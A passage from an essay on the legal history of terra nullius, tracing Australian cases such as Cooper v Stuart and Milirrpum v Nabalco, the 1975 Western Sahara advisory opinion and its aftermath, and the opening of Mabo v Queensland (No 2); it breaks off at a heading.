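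The right of occupancy was much weaker than ownership. Its holders could lawfully sell only to the government, which could set the price and send troops. Georgia defied the decision in *Worcester*, and the federal government did not enforce it. Still, a people with a right of occupancy could demand a negotiation and bring a claim to court, which an Aboriginal clan in 1847 could not do.

### Why Australia differed

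Banner begins his explanation with Cook's voyage. Cook and the naturalist Joseph Banks reported that the country had very few people and that they did not farm. The explorers had seen only part of the coast, and Banks guessed that the interior was empty. Banner puts the population at between one and one and a half million. Cook and Banks also reported that the people wanted nothing the British offered, which would make it hard to buy land from them, and that they were unlikely to fight. When a government committee asked Banks whether the natives would obstruct a landing of 500 men, he said "Certainly not" and predicted that they would abandon the country to the newcomers.

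Buying land was often cheaper than fighting for it. Henry Knox, the first American secretary of war, advised Congress that a small payment could extinguish a claim that might otherwise "cost much blood and infinitely more money". In Australia, the British expected little resistance, so taking the land seemed cheaper. Who arrived first also mattered. Small parties of traders and settlers reached North America and New Zealand before any effective government, and they bought land because they were too weak to seize it. The first British settlers in Australia came with a government expedition and marines.

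This explains the policy in 1788, when the British knew little about the country. By the 1830s they knew far more, and many thought the policy unjust. Philip Gidley King, a former governor of New South Wales, had already called Aboriginal people "the real Proprietors of the Soil" in 1807. In 1837 a House of Commons committee concluded that the settlers had taken the land with no title except superior force. But every landowner's title in New South Wales came from the Crown, so admitting that the Crown had not owned the land would have put all those titles in doubt. Most critics therefore asked the government for compensation or reserves for Aboriginal people rather than recognition of their ownership.

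Banner supports this with a contrasting case from New England, where many colonists held land originally bought from Indians. When the imperial government announced in the 1680s that Indians could convey no title, Boston merchants protested that by this logic nobody in the colony owned "a Foot of Land", and the government backed down. Landowners' reliance on purchased titles thus protected the policy of purchase, just as reliance on Crown grants later protected the policy of taking land.

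The argument is persuasive for New South Wales and less so for South Australia, where there were no settlers' titles to protect at the start. In 1835 the Colonial Office told the commissioners planning the colony that it had "not the slightest ground for disputing" the inhabitants' title to the soil. The commissioners promised to protect that title "wherever such right may be found to exist", but left their own agents to decide where it existed. Settlers then took the land much as they had elsewhere, and the government set aside small plots under the control of a colonial official. In 1841 George Fife Angas, one of the colony's founders, told a parliamentary committee that each Aboriginal family had had an accurately defined district and that the whites had dispossessed them wherever they settled. He proposed putting a tenth of the unsold land in trust. Aboriginal title probably went unprotected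 in South Australia because the commissioners had land to sell and nobody could force them to pay the inhabitants for it.

### A park in Sydney

In 1889 the Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from the colonies, confirmed Australia's classification in a dispute over ten acres wanted for a public park. Bar News' *Alexandria Park* recounts that Governor Brisbane granted William Hutchinson 1,400 acres in Sydney in 1823, on terms that let the government take back up to ten acres for public purposes. When the government did so decades later, Cooper, who by then held the land, objected.

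Cooper argued that the reservation broke the English rule against perpetuities, which strikes down rights in land that may take effect too far in the future. The judges in *Cooper v Stuart* therefore had to decide whether that rule had been part of the law of New South Wales in 1823, which depended on how the colony had acquired English law. Lord Watson contrasted colonies that had an established system of law with a territory that was "practically unoccupied", without settled inhabitants or settled law, when Britain peacefully annexed it. He placed New South Wales in the second group. English law had applied there from the start, but only so far as it suited the young colony, and the judges thought that restricting the Crown's grants in this way did not suit it, so the government kept its park.

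No Aboriginal person was a party to the case, and nobody presented evidence about who had lived in New South Wales in 1788 or what laws they had. Cooper and the government agreed that English land law governed the colony and disagreed only about one of its rules. In 1819 the law officers had called the country uninhabited, which was plainly untrue. Lord Watson instead called it "practically unoccupied", which is harder to refute because it lets a judge admit that people lived there and still give them no legal weight.

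### Lord Sumner's scale

The Privy Council had to consider inhabitants' claims to land directly in *In re Southern Rhodesia* (1919). The British South Africa Company had taken over the territory in the 1890s, and the judges had to decide whether the company, the Crown, the settlers or the native peoples owned the land not yet granted to anyone. This time they heard an argument for the native peoples, which sympathisers in Britain had paid for.

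Lord Sumner thought that whether a court could enforce a people's rights depended on how developed their ideas of property were. Some tribes, he wrote, were "so low in the scale of social organization" that a court could not reconcile their ideas of rights and duties with those of civilised society. Other indigenous peoples, in his view, had legal ideas nearly as precise as English ones, and a court could enforce their rights once it had understood them. He placed the peoples of Southern Rhodesia closer to the first group and held that the land belonged to the Crown.

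A people could in principle present evidence that it stood near the top of the scale, and since Sumner thought Europeans had to study some legal ideas before they could understand them, a first impression should not have been enough. But he did not say how precise those ideas had to be, and claimants had to prove that their institutions resembled English ones before a court would ask what they owned. Two years later, in *Amodu Tijani v Secretary, Southern Nigeria*, the Privy Council warned judges against forcing native title into English categories. Lavery thinks this warning in effect repudiated Sumner's approach, but Australian government lawyers were still relying on that approach half a century later.

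### The Yolngu in court

An Australian court first tried an Aboriginal people's claim to its land in 1970. The Yolngu live on the Gove Peninsula, in the far north-east of the Northern Territory. The peninsula formally became part of New South Wales in 1788, but its first white residents, who were missionaries, arrived only in 1935. In the 1960s the federal government took land out of the Yolngu reserve and leased it to the company Nabalco to mine bauxite, the ore of aluminium. The Yolngu protested to Parliament in 1963 with petitions on bark, and in December 1968 they sued.

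In *Milirrpum v Nabalco*, the Yolngu accepted British sovereignty and disputed only that it gave the Crown ownership of their land. Their barrister, Edward Woodward, argued that under the English law brought to Australia, native peoples kept their own rights in land until someone validly ended them. The government relied on Lord Sumner's scale, arguing that the Yolngu stood so low on it that an Australian court could not recognise their customs as law, let alone as property rights.

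Justice Richard Blackburn heard the case for about fifty days. Neate (2021), in *50 years after the Gove land rights judgment*, describes a long argument over whether the judge could admit the evidence. The Yolngu had no written records, so witnesses made statements such as "My father told me that this was Rirratjingu land", the Rirratjingu being one of the clans. Courts normally exclude such statements because they are hearsay. The government insisted on the ordinary rules. It also objected to evidence from the anthropologists W. E. H. Stanner and Ronald Berndt, because they had learned much of what they knew by talking to Aboriginal people.

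Blackburn admitted the evidence of the Yolngu system. English courts already made an exception to the hearsay rule for what dead people had said about ancient public rights, and he thought the reason for that exception applied here. He held that an anthropologist could rely on conversations as a doctor relies on what patients report. He also pointed out that it would be circular to exclude evidence of the system on the ground that the law did not yet recognise it.

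He found that the evidence showed "a subtle and elaborate system" that gave the Yolngu a stable social order and was remarkably free of personal whim. He wrote that if any system deserved the phrase "a government of laws, and not of men", it was this one, and he held that he had to recognise it as a system of law.

Lord Watson had classed New South Wales as a settled colony on the ground that it had no settled law. Blackburn found an elaborate body of law, still in use after nearly two centuries, but held that this did not change the colony's class. He reasoned that once the courts had assigned a colony to a class, the assignment became a matter of law, and a later judge could not undo it by re-examining the history. New South Wales was a settled colony, and "every square inch" of it had become the Crown's property at its foundation, as NFSA quotes him. He found no authority for the idea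 that communal native title had ever been part of Australian law, and he did not think a single trial judge could create the doctrine.

This reasoning has some merit. The Privy Council still ranked above every Australian court, and a colony's class affected far more than Aboriginal land, including which English rules had been in force and from what date. A legal system can hardly let each new litigant reopen such a question with fresh historical evidence. But the need for certainty about whether English law applied does not settle who owned the land when that law arrived. The Yolngu had offered the judge a way to separate the two questions by accepting that New South Wales was British and under English law from the start. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* in 1992, the High Court rejected the chain of cases largely by separating these questions.

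Blackburn's supporting authorities were weaker than his tone suggests. He said that lawyers had always read Blackstone's "desert and uncultivated" to cover land with "uncivilized inhabitants in a primitive state of society", but Lavery notes that he cited no source for this. He also drew on the American jurist James Kent for a "philosophical justification" for more advanced peoples dispossessing less advanced ones. Lavery shows that Kent made a similar argument in the first edition of his *Commentaries on American Law*, in 1828, but dropped it from the second after the Supreme Court ruled the other way. Lavery concludes that Blackburn relied on the first edition, but he may have used the second. The page number he gave does not fit the first edition, as Lavery admits, but it does fit a passage in the second where Kent reports the early colonists' confidence in this doctrine and then dismisses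 such ideas as "loose opinions". If so, Blackburn presented as a justification a belief that Kent had described as discarded.

Blackburn gave two further reasons why the Yolngu would have lost. One was that he was not satisfied that the ancestors of the Rirratjingu and Gumatj clans had held the same areas in 1788 as the clans now claimed. He called this the hardest question of fact in the case.

He also held that the clans' relation to their land was not property. He reasoned that property generally involves rights to use a thing, to exclude others from it and to transfer it. Individual members used the land, but he did not think the clan itself had a right to use it. He saw no clear right to exclude outsiders, and the Yolngu themselves denied that they could give the land away. He recognised that the clans had religious duties to care for the land, and found it more natural to say that the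 clan belonged to the land than the other way round.

This is a more serious argument than Lord Sumner's scale, because Blackburn treated Yolngu law as law and examined what rights it contained. He also took seriously the warning in *Amodu Tijani* about English categories. Yet the three rights he looked for are those that ordinarily make up English ownership, and English law does not always require all of them. A tenant whose lease forbids any transfer, for example, still has an interest in the land. Woodward had told the court that the Yolngu bond with the land was "inextinguishable" and more real than freehold. Under Blackburn's test, the strength of that bond counted against them, because people who could never part with their land lacked one of the three rights.

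The Yolngu did not appeal. Woodward advised against it because he expected no better result from the High Court of the day and feared that its judges might throw doubt on the findings about Aboriginal law, which he thought would be enough to win a political argument. He was right about the politics. Blackburn privately circulated a five-page paper proposing a statutory scheme of Aboriginal title. In 1973 a new government appointed Woodward to work out how to recognise land rights in the Northern Territory, and an Act of 1976 provided for Aboriginal freehold over reserves there. The Act made an exception for one territory and left the general rule in place. NFSA records that in 1975 a High Court judge described the Crown's original ownership of the land as "not in doubt".

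## The Western Sahara advisory opinion of 1975

Blackburn thought that old decisions obliged him to treat New South Wales as a settled colony, whatever the evidence showed. The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, had no such decisions to follow when it considered terra nullius four years later. In *Western Sahara* (1975), all sixteen judges agreed that the territory, a desert on the Atlantic coast between Morocco and Mauritania, was not terra nullius when Spain colonised it in the 1880s. None of the governments before the court had argued that it was. The governments disagreed over who should have the territory once Spain left.

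### Why the General Assembly asked

*Separate Opinion of Judge de Castro* (1975) traces the dispute to Allal El Fassi, a Moroccan nationalist of the 1950s. El Fassi wanted a Greater Morocco that included Western Sahara, all of Mauritania and parts of Algeria and Mali, and he recalled that people laughed when he first proposed it. By 1957 the Moroccan government was making similar claims at the United Nations, and in 1960 it unsuccessfully opposed Mauritania's independence. That December the General Assembly adopted resolution 1514, which declared that colonial peoples have a right to self-determination, or to decide their own political future. From 1966 Morocco itself called for Western Sahara's independence and voted for resolutions asking Spain to hold a referendum there.

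In August 1974 Spain announced that it would hold the referendum in the first half of 1975. King Hassan II of Morocco objected. He said that Spain regarded the Sahara as *res nullius*, and he proposed that the two governments ask the Court to arbitrate. Spain did not accept, and its representative told the Assembly that Spain had never called the Sahara *res nullius* and that Saharans lived there.

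According to de Castro, who was himself Spanish, the question attacked a claim that Spain denied making because this suited Morocco. If Spain's title depended on the land having had no owner, a ruling that the land was not ownerless would imply that somebody had owned it, and Morocco was the only neighbouring Muslim state at the time. This argument overlooks the possibility that the territory belonged to its inhabitants.

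Morocco took its proposal to the General Assembly, which may ask the Court for an advisory opinion. Such an opinion formally answers a legal question but does not bind states as a judgment does. Morocco wanted decolonisation to mean the return of lost provinces. Mauritania also claimed the territory, but said nothing in the Court's answer should impede self-determination. Algeria said the population's opinion should be decisive. Spain still wanted its referendum. It argued that the Court should refuse to answer because the Assembly had already chosen a method of decolonisation and the legal position in 1884 was only of academic interest.

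Many African delegations disliked Morocco's first draft because it did not mention the Saharans' right to self-determination. The sponsors added this right to the text, but Kenya's representative still complained that the Assembly was being asked to treat the inhabitants "as chattels and not as people". On 13 December 1974 the Assembly adopted resolution 3292 by 87 votes to none, with 43 abstentions. The Assembly also urged Spain to postpone the referendum, which gave Morocco some of what it wanted before the case began.

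The Assembly put two questions to the Court:

1. When Spain colonised Western Sahara, was it "a territory belonging to no one (terra nullius)"?
2. If it was not, what legal ties did it have with the Kingdom of Morocco and "the Mauritanian entity"?

Delegates used the phrase "Mauritanian entity" because no Mauritanian state existed in the 1880s. The judges voted separately on whether to answer each question and on the answer itself.

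| Decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the first question | 13 | 3 |
| Answer the second question | 14 | 2 |
| Western Sahara was not terra nullius | 16 | 0 |
| It had certain legal ties with Morocco | 14 | 2 |
| It had certain legal ties with the Mauritanian entity | 15 | 1 |

Morocco, Mauritania, Spain, Algeria and Zaire addressed the judges in the summer of 1975. As Mundy (2008), in *The Question of Sovereignty in the Western Sahara Conflict*, notes, nobody allowed Sahrawi nationalists to present a case. (Sahrawi is the name for the people of the territory.)

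### How the Court answered the first question

The Court's reasoning on terra nullius takes up only five paragraphs, 79 to 83.

The Court first decided to interpret the question under the law in force from 1884, when Spain proclaimed a protectorate over Río de Oro, the southern part of the territory. This follows the rule of intertemporal law, under which a tribunal judges a past act by the law of its time. Huber gave the classic statement of the rule in the *Island of Palmas* case, where he added that a state which acquires a right under old law must also maintain it as the law changes. One reason states want such a rule is that many borders come from wars that were lawful at the time, and nearly all of them would be open to dispute if lawyers applied today's ban on conquest to the eighteenth century.

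Applying the law of the 1880s has a drawback for colonised peoples, because the colonising states had largely made that law themselves. If those states had all treated nomads' land as ownerless, the Court would have had to conclude by this method that Western Sahara was terra nullius.

The Court next defined terra nullius under that law as territory that belonged to no one. Occupation was valid only if the territory had that status at the time, so the question was whether Spain could have acquired Western Sahara by occupation. Terra nullius in this sense concerns sovereignty over a territory, not ownership of a particular well or pasture.

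In paragraph 80, the Court said that, whatever jurists may have thought, states at the time did not in practice treat a territory as terra nullius if its inhabitants were "tribes or peoples having a social and political organization". It thereby set aside the views of Westlake, Fiore and everyone else who had required a European kind of government. States generally acquired such territories through agreements with local rulers, and the Court classed these agreements as "derivative roots of title". It gave no examples of this practice in the paragraph.

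The Court found that the peoples of Western Sahara were nomads organised in tribes, under chiefs competent to represent them. A sheikh led each tribe with the assent of an assembly of its leading members, and each tribe had its own customary law alongside Koranic law. The tribes grew crops where rain allowed and otherwise lived by herding. This would have counted against them, at least in part, under Vattel's cultivation test, but the Court did not consider how well they farmed.

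Spain's own conduct also suggested that the territory was not terra nullius. In a royal order of 26 December 1884, the Spanish king took Río de Oro under his protection on the basis of documents that "independent tribes" had signed with a representative of a private society, the Sociedad Española de Africanistas. Spain also did not claim to be occupying terra nullius when it later negotiated the northern boundary with France.

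That answered the first question, so the Court said it did not need to decide whether the tribes had been subject to the Sultan of Morocco or had formed part of a Mauritanian entity. It thereby rejected the inference that de Castro suspected Morocco of inviting, since the territory's own inhabitants could keep it from being terra nullius.

The Court also declined to assess the agreements with the chiefs, because the Assembly had not asked whether Spain's title was lawful. Its reasoning ruled out occupation as a basis for Spanish rule, but the Court did not decide whether Spain had another. If the agreements were worthless, Spain acquired nothing by them either.

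Some judges doubted that the question was worth asking. Dillard (1975), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Dillard*, points out that terra nullius usually matters when a rival state challenges an occupation, as in the disputes over Eastern Greenland and Clipperton Island, and nobody was challenging Spain's in this way. He saw some use in the question because a finding of terra nullius would have defeated both the Moroccan and Mauritanian claims. Judge Gros, in a declaration printed with the opinion, called it a sterile exercise to apply a concept that no government had relied on at the time. He still voted with the others because he thought the independent tribes had exercised enough authority in practice to keep the territory from being terra nullius.

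### Allegiance to the Sultan

On the second question, Morocco claimed that it had possessed Western Sahara since time immemorial. It compared its claim to Denmark's, which had won all of Greenland in 1933 on evidence of fairly little activity there. The Court replied that a little activity may be enough in a thinly populated country where no other state has a competing claim, but organised tribes were constantly crossing Western Sahara and often fighting each other. Their presence meant that Morocco needed clearer evidence of its authority, although Crawford describes local people's use of land as only tangentially relevant to disputes between states.

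Morocco also asked the Court to consider what kind of state it had been. The Sultan's state rested on Islam and the allegiance of tribes more than on a defined territory. Moroccans distinguished the Bled Makhzen, the areas the Sultan actually governed, from the Bled Siba, where tribes did not submit to him. Morocco described the Bled Siba as a form of decentralisation in which tribes still accepted the Sultan's spiritual authority. The opposing view was that the Sultan collected no taxes and raised no troops there, and that the tribes chose their own caids, or local governors.

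The Court accepted that international law does not require a state to take any particular form, but said that allegiance is evidence of sovereignty only if it is real and shown by acts accepting the ruler's political authority. It found little evidence of such acts in Western Sahara. Almost all the Sultan's decrees about caids concerned places inside present-day Morocco. There was no convincing evidence that he had collected taxes in the territory, and his expeditions of 1882 and 1886 had stopped well north of it. The Regheibat, one of the most prominent tribes, were independent.

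The exception was the Tekna, a confederation of tribes based in southern Morocco. Some Tekna nomads spent part of the year in Western Sahara and part in the territory of caids who represented the Sultan. The Court found that the Sultan had exercised some authority over these nomads through the caids.

Morocco's best foreign evidence was probably a set of treaties about shipwrecks. In an 1861 treaty with Spain, the Sultan promised to use his authority to save Spanish crews wrecked at Wad Noun or elsewhere on its coast. In 1863 people living more than 180 miles south of Cape Noun captured nine fishermen from a Spanish vessel, the *Esmeralda*, and demanded a ransom. Spain asked the Sultan to help, and the men were eventually reported free and in the hands of Sheikh Beyrouk, a powerful local leader in the Noun. Morocco argued that Spain had thereby recognised the Sultan's sovereignty over the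 coast. The Court concluded that Spain had recognised only his influence over the captors, which he used to negotiate a ransom. This seems right, since a government that controlled the coast would not normally have to bargain with its own subjects to free prisoners.

An 1895 agreement with Britain is harder to dismiss. It stated that the land between the Wad Draa and Cape Bojador "belongs to the territory of Morocco". The Court read this as a British promise not to dispute Morocco's future claims there, because British officials had repeatedly written that Morocco ended at the Draa. Ammoun (1975) objects in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Ammoun* that a clear text needs no interpretation, and he blames Britain's later denials on its secret 1904 deal with France. He has a point about the wording, but the 1904 deal cannot explain the letters the Court relied on, which were written around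 the time of the 1895 agreement.

Agreements between the colonial powers were even less reliable as evidence of where Morocco ended. In 1904 France told Spain that Sakiet El Hamra, the northern part of Western Sahara, lay outside Morocco. In 1911, when France wanted to keep Germany out, France and Germany described Morocco in terms that seemed to include Sakiet El Hamra. The Court treated such statements as bargains over spheres of influence and gave them little weight.

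The International Court of Justice found a legal tie of allegiance between the Sultan of Morocco and some of the tribes of Western Sahara, but no tie of territorial sovereignty. A French citizen who spends every winter in a Spanish village remains subject to France in many ways, but her presence does not make the village French. Likewise, a Tekna nomad's loyalty to the Sultan did not make every pasture he visited part of Morocco.

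Ammoun thought this distinction did not fit the Moroccan state. The Sultan held legislative, executive and spiritual power, so in Ammoun's view allegiance to him was allegiance to the state and therefore a tie of sovereignty. Forster (1975), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Forster*, also thought the ties showed a state power akin to sovereignty, exercised in a desert that was difficult to reach. These judges were right not to treat a European state with fixed borders as the only model. But if a ruler's territory extended wherever his followers travelled, several rulers would have held the same desert, and the Sultan would still not have held the lands of the independent Regheibat.

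Gros thought the ties were ethnic, religious or cultural rather than legal, and objected that the Court could not say which tribes owed allegiance or for how long. He still voted with the majority, partly because the Court had put its findings on ties and sovereignty into a single paragraph and he agreed with the finding on sovereignty. De Castro also rejected the finding of other legal ties, and Dillard thought the evidence for it questionable. The vote of 14 to 2 therefore overstates how much the judges agreed.

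### Wells on both sides of a border

Mauritania argued that Western Sahara had belonged to the Bilad Shinguitti, a region whose emirates and tribes shared a language, a religion and a way of life. It conceded that this region had not been a state, or even a confederation, and suggested calling it a people or a nation.

The Court asked whether the Bilad Shinguitti, the claimed Mauritanian entity, existed in law separately from the emirates and tribes that composed it. It took its test from an earlier case about the United Nations, which can hold rights that its member states must respect. The emirates and tribes had no common institution that could hold such rights, and many were independent of each other. The Court therefore found that no Mauritanian entity had held sovereignty over Western Sahara or included it.

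The International Court of Justice did find legal ties of another kind between Western Sahara and the tribes of present-day Mauritania. The nomads moved with the seasons across what later became colonial borders, and a tribe might have its burial ground on one side and its date palms on the other. By custom, a lasting water-hole generally belonged to the tribe that had first brought it into use, but others could drink there, subject to rules about who went first and how much they took. The tribes generally shared pasture, while land fit for crops was more often subject to separate rights. The Court held that these customs gave the nomads rights, including some rights to land, and that these rights formed the legal ties.

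This finding has received less attention than the one on terra nullius, but it bears directly on step 4 of the colonial argument. The Court recognised that people with no land register and no fixed homes had rights in land that came entirely from tribal custom and Koranic law. These rights did not depend on having a state, or even a common government.

### Ammoun's broader rule

Ammoun wanted to reject terra nullius for any inhabited territory, and drew on two advocates who had addressed the Court. Nicolas Bayona-Ba-Meya of Zaire argued that a people's sovereignty is based on their ancestral tie to the land they come from and return to when they die. Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria argued that powerful states had changed their definition of ownerless land to suit themselves. He said it covered any land that was not Roman in Roman times, any land without a Christian ruler in the sixteenth and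 seventeenth centuries, and any land that did not belong to a so-called civilised state in the nineteenth.

Paragraph 80 is more cautiously worded. It protects peoples with "a social and political organization", so someone has to decide whether a people has one. The Saharan tribes had sheikhs and assemblies that an outsider could easily recognise. A people who settled their affairs through kinship and ceremony, without a chief who could sign a document, might have found it much harder to show that they were organized in this way. Lindley had applied a similar test and concluded that the peoples of Australia did not meet it.

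The Court held that land inhabited by organised peoples was not terra nullius. It did not say whether land inhabited by an unorganised people was, because the Saharan tribes were organised and the question did not arise. Ammoun described paragraph 80 as a considerable step towards his own position. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia drew on the advisory opinion when it rejected terra nullius as a bar to native title.

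Ammoun's rule has the advantage that a visitor only has to notice whether people live in a place, without judging their institutions. It would still leave some hard cases, such as a large island that a few families visit to fish, but these are rare compared with the peoples whose institutions Europeans misjudged.

Ammoun's position is difficult to reconcile with his own history, however, if it is read as an account of the law in 1884. He says the powers at the Berlin Conference regarded sub-Saharan Africa as "an immense terra nullius", whereas the majority says states did not regard the land of organised peoples that way. If Ammoun is right about what the powers thought, the rule he prefers was not the law they followed. He seems to accept this, since he recommends the rule as the concept that "should be adopted today".

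Rejecting terra nullius protects the inhabitants of a territory from the claim that their land had no owner, but a neighbouring ruler can still claim that it was his. Ammoun thought that the Saharans' territory, at least in the north, had belonged to Morocco, and he suggested that their separatist tendencies were the result of a foreign presence.

### Treaties with African rulers

The record in Africa partly supports the majority's account. European powers made many treaties with African rulers and used them to contest each other's claims. France based much of its claim north of the Congo River on an 1880 treaty with the Makoko, the ruler of the Teke. The association through which King Leopold II of Belgium claimed the Congo basin gathered hundreds of treaties and used them to argue for recognition as a state.

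Many of these treaties were poor evidence of consent. In April 1884 the chiefs of Ngombi and Mafela supposedly gave Leopold's association all their sovereign rights forever, and promised it labour, in return for a present of cloth and one more piece a month for each chief. Spain's agreements in the Sahara had other defects. In July 1886 Spanish explorers signed two treaties at Ijil, one with the Emir of the Adrar and one with tribes living nearer the coast. Ammoun complained that the Spaniards who signed were private persons with no authority from their government. Spain never ratified the treaty with the Emir.

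The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 did not settle the legal effect of such treaties. Its General Act required a power that took new territory on the African coast to notify the others and to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights. It did not declare Africa ownerless, but it also did not adopt Kasson's proposal to require the inhabitants' agreement. Neither Ammoun's description of the conference nor the majority's general account of state practice quite fits this outcome.

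It is also unclear what the treaties show about the law. A government might sign one because it believed that a chief was sovereign, or because the treaty would help it in a dispute with France. Westlake, after all, thought that a European state could acquire sovereignty without such a chief's consent. But a treaty would help against France only if France accepted that the chief had something to cede, so even cynical treaty-making depended on some recognition of African rulers. The Court's account seems roughly right about how the powers justified their claims to each other, but much less reliable about whether they respected the people they signed with.

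### Land that colonial states called vacant

If a chief validly ceded sovereignty, the new ruler could govern the chief's people, but they would still own their fields and forests. Colonial governments in Africa avoided this limit through their domestic law.

In July 1885 the government of Leopold's new Congo Free State decreed that vacant land belonged to the state. It also barred anyone from dispossessing Africans of the land they occupied, so the decree's effect depended on what counted as vacant. Officials generally took occupied land to mean villages and the fields around them. Villagers also hunted, gathered food and left old fields fallow over much larger areas, which became state property.

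The consequences were severe because the forests contained rubber. From 1891 Leopold reserved the rubber and ivory of the vacant lands for the state and its concession companies, whose agents used violence to make villagers collect them. In 1905 a commission of inquiry that Leopold had appointed pointed out that most land in the Congo had never been cultivated. Treating uncultivated land as vacant therefore gave the state nearly the whole country.

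French law reached a similar result through the Civil Code, which, unlike Roman law, gives ownerless property to the state. In 1899 France applied this principle to the French Congo, declaring vacant and ownerless land there to be state property. It gave concessions over most of the colony to forty companies. A 1904 decree extended the principle to French West Africa, with some protection for land that communities held collectively. A 1935 decree added land that had no formal title and that nobody had used or occupied for ten years. This could include fields under long fallow and pastures that herders needed only in the worst droughts.

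A colonial power could treat African rulers as sovereign when it wanted them to sign treaties and then treat their people's land as ownerless. It claimed sovereignty by treaty, so it did not need terra nullius in the Court's sense. The cultivation test reappeared at step 4, in decrees that determined which land had an owner. Paragraph 80 concerns only how states acquired sovereignty, so it would not have invalidated these decrees. The Court's finding about the nomads' wells and pastures is more useful for challenging them, because it shows that people can have rights in land they occupy for only part of the year.

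### After the opinion

The Court delivered its opinion on 16 October 1975. It found no ties that might affect the right to self-determination "through the free and genuine expression of the will" of the territory's peoples. Within hours King Hassan cited the ties of allegiance and announced that 350,000 Moroccan civilians would march into the territory. The marchers crossed the border on 6 November. On 14 November Spain agreed to leave and hand the administration to Morocco and Mauritania.

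The Polisario Front, a Sahrawi independence movement founded in 1973, fought both Morocco and Mauritania. It proclaimed a Sahrawi republic in 1976. Mauritania gave up its claim in 1979, and Morocco took over the Mauritanian share of the territory. A 1991 ceasefire brought in a United Nations mission to organise a referendum, but the two sides could not agree on who was entitled to vote, and the referendum never took place.

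Morocco has long maintained that allegiance to the Sultan amounted to sovereignty under the public law of an Islamic state. This is close to Ammoun's view, and the majority considered and rejected it. *On Additional Issues in the Western Sahara Advisory Opinion* (2021), published by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, makes a different criticism. It argues that the Assembly asked only about terra nullius and legal ties, so the Court's statements on territorial sovereignty and self-determination were politically motivated additions. The objection is weak on sovereignty, because Morocco itself had presented its legal ties to the Court as ties of sovereignty. As for self-determination, the Assembly had reaffirmed that right in the same resolution that asked the questions.

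The Polisario Front relies on the Court's rejection of Moroccan sovereignty and its support for self-determination. Mundy goes further and argues that the Court found the Sahrawis to be the sovereign power in Western Sahara. The Court never said this, but it is a reasonable inference from paragraph 80, since the chiefs could hardly transfer a sovereignty that nobody had. The Court left the Assembly some discretion over how the people should exercise their right, although Mundy says it called for an immediate referendum. He also describes the vote of 14 to 2 as a vote against Morocco, although the judges approved a finding that Morocco had had certain legal ties with the territory.

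Fifty years of Moroccan settlement have made it harder to decide whose will counts. *Spatial and Demographic Dimensions of Sovereignty in Western Sahara* argues that the right to self-determination belongs to the Sahrawi people as a whole, including those outside the territory, and not to whoever lives there now. Many Sahrawis have spent their lives in refugee camps in Algeria. If the right belonged to the current population, a state could take a territory, move its own citizens in and win a vote. The Court of Justice of the European Union took a similar view in October 2024. It held that two trade agreements between the EU and Morocco could not apply to Western Sahara without the consent of its people, whom it distinguished from the territory's present inhabitants.

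Diplomatic support has shifted towards Morocco, which controls most of the territory. The Polisario Front, which declared the ceasefire over in November 2020, holds a strip in the east and south. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty in December 2020. On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797 by eleven votes to none. Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria did not vote. The Council supported negotiations based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty and said that such autonomy could be a most feasible outcome. It also called for a mutually acceptable solution that provides for self-determination. The Polisario Front still demands a referendum with independence as an option.

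Whether autonomy is compatible with the 1975 opinion depends on how the parties arrive at it. Dillard wrote that it is "for the people to determine the destiny of the territory", and that any free choice they make satisfies self-determination. On that view the Sahrawis could accept Moroccan sovereignty, but the Security Council and Morocco could not accept it for them. Resolution 2797 extended the United Nations mission only until 31 October 2026, and the territory remains on the United Nations list of territories not yet decolonised.

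## Mabo v Queensland (No 2), 1992

The Murray Islands are three small islands in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. The Meriam people lived there for generations before Europeans came, and still do. Queensland annexed the islands in 1879. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), six of the seven judges of the High Court of Australia held that annexation gave the Crown sovereignty over the islands but not ownership of the Meriam's land. They applied the same rule to the mainland, which meant overruling the line of cases that began with *Attorney-General v Brown*.

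### Garden land on Mer

Most of what the judges knew about Mer came from Justice Moynihan of the Supreme Court of Queensland, who heard the evidence. He found that the Meriam lived in named villages along the beach and gardened the higher ground in the middle of the island. They identified a garden by the name of its locality and, if necessary, the name of a person. Nobody had surveyed the island. Boundaries followed landmarks that the islanders knew, such as a particular tree or a mound of rocks.

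Gardening mattered more to the Meriam than fishing. Families needed surplus produce for marriages, adoptions and funerals, and a man's standing depended on his skill as a gardener, so people kept show gardens and grew huge yams. Boys learned by working with their fathers, and people generally expected land to pass down the male line. Moynihan found no idea of public or general community ownership among the islanders, who regarded all the land as belonging to individuals or groups.

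Moynihan did not find a clear set of rules for land on Mer. From the late nineteenth century, an Island Court heard land disputes and tried to apply consistent principles, but its main concern was keeping the peace. Moynihan thought that control of a plot ultimately depended on what the community would accept and how far a man could impose his will. Queensland argued that nobody could state a precise system of title or inheritance on Mer. Justices Deane and Gaudron agreed, but thought that the families' rights still went far beyond the minimum the law required.

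The Meriam also had little government of the kind Europeans looked for. A ship's captain who called in the 1830s reported that they "acknowledge no chief". No one had authority over the whole island until 1878, when a man known as Harry gained it after a Queensland magistrate advised the people to choose a chief. Lindley's test was whether a people acted together politically, so he might well have classed Mer before 1878 as open to occupation, even though every garden on it had an owner.

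Queensland and Britain annexed the islands to control the strait and its pearl fishery, protect shipwrecked crews and the islanders, and bring everyone there under Queensland law. They do not seem to have been trying to acquire the land.

Officials soon learned that the land had owners. In 1882 Captain Pennefather, who had visited the islands for Queensland, reported that the Meriam were "very tenacious of their ownership of the land". They had divided the island into small properties, which fathers handed down to sons. They refused to sell at any price, but rented small portions to outsiders who gathered sea cucumbers. In 1886 the acting government resident at Thursday Island, the region's administrative centre, wrote that he was inclined to think every acre had an owner, and had no doubt that "every grove or single tree of any value" did. He could not see how to apply Queensland's land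 laws there, and warned that the government would have to compensate islanders for anything it took.

These reports had no effect on the law. Under *Brown*, the Crown owned all land it had not granted, and the Meriam had no grant. Reports of Aboriginal land ownership on the mainland had also left the law unchanged. James Stephen, whose 1822 advice had treated New South Wales as uninhabited, wrote in 1841 that it was "an important and unexpected fact" that tribes in South Australia had owned land.

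In practice, Queensland mostly left the Meriam alone. It reserved the islands for their use in 1882 and removed trespassers when the Meriam asked.

### From the claim to the judgment

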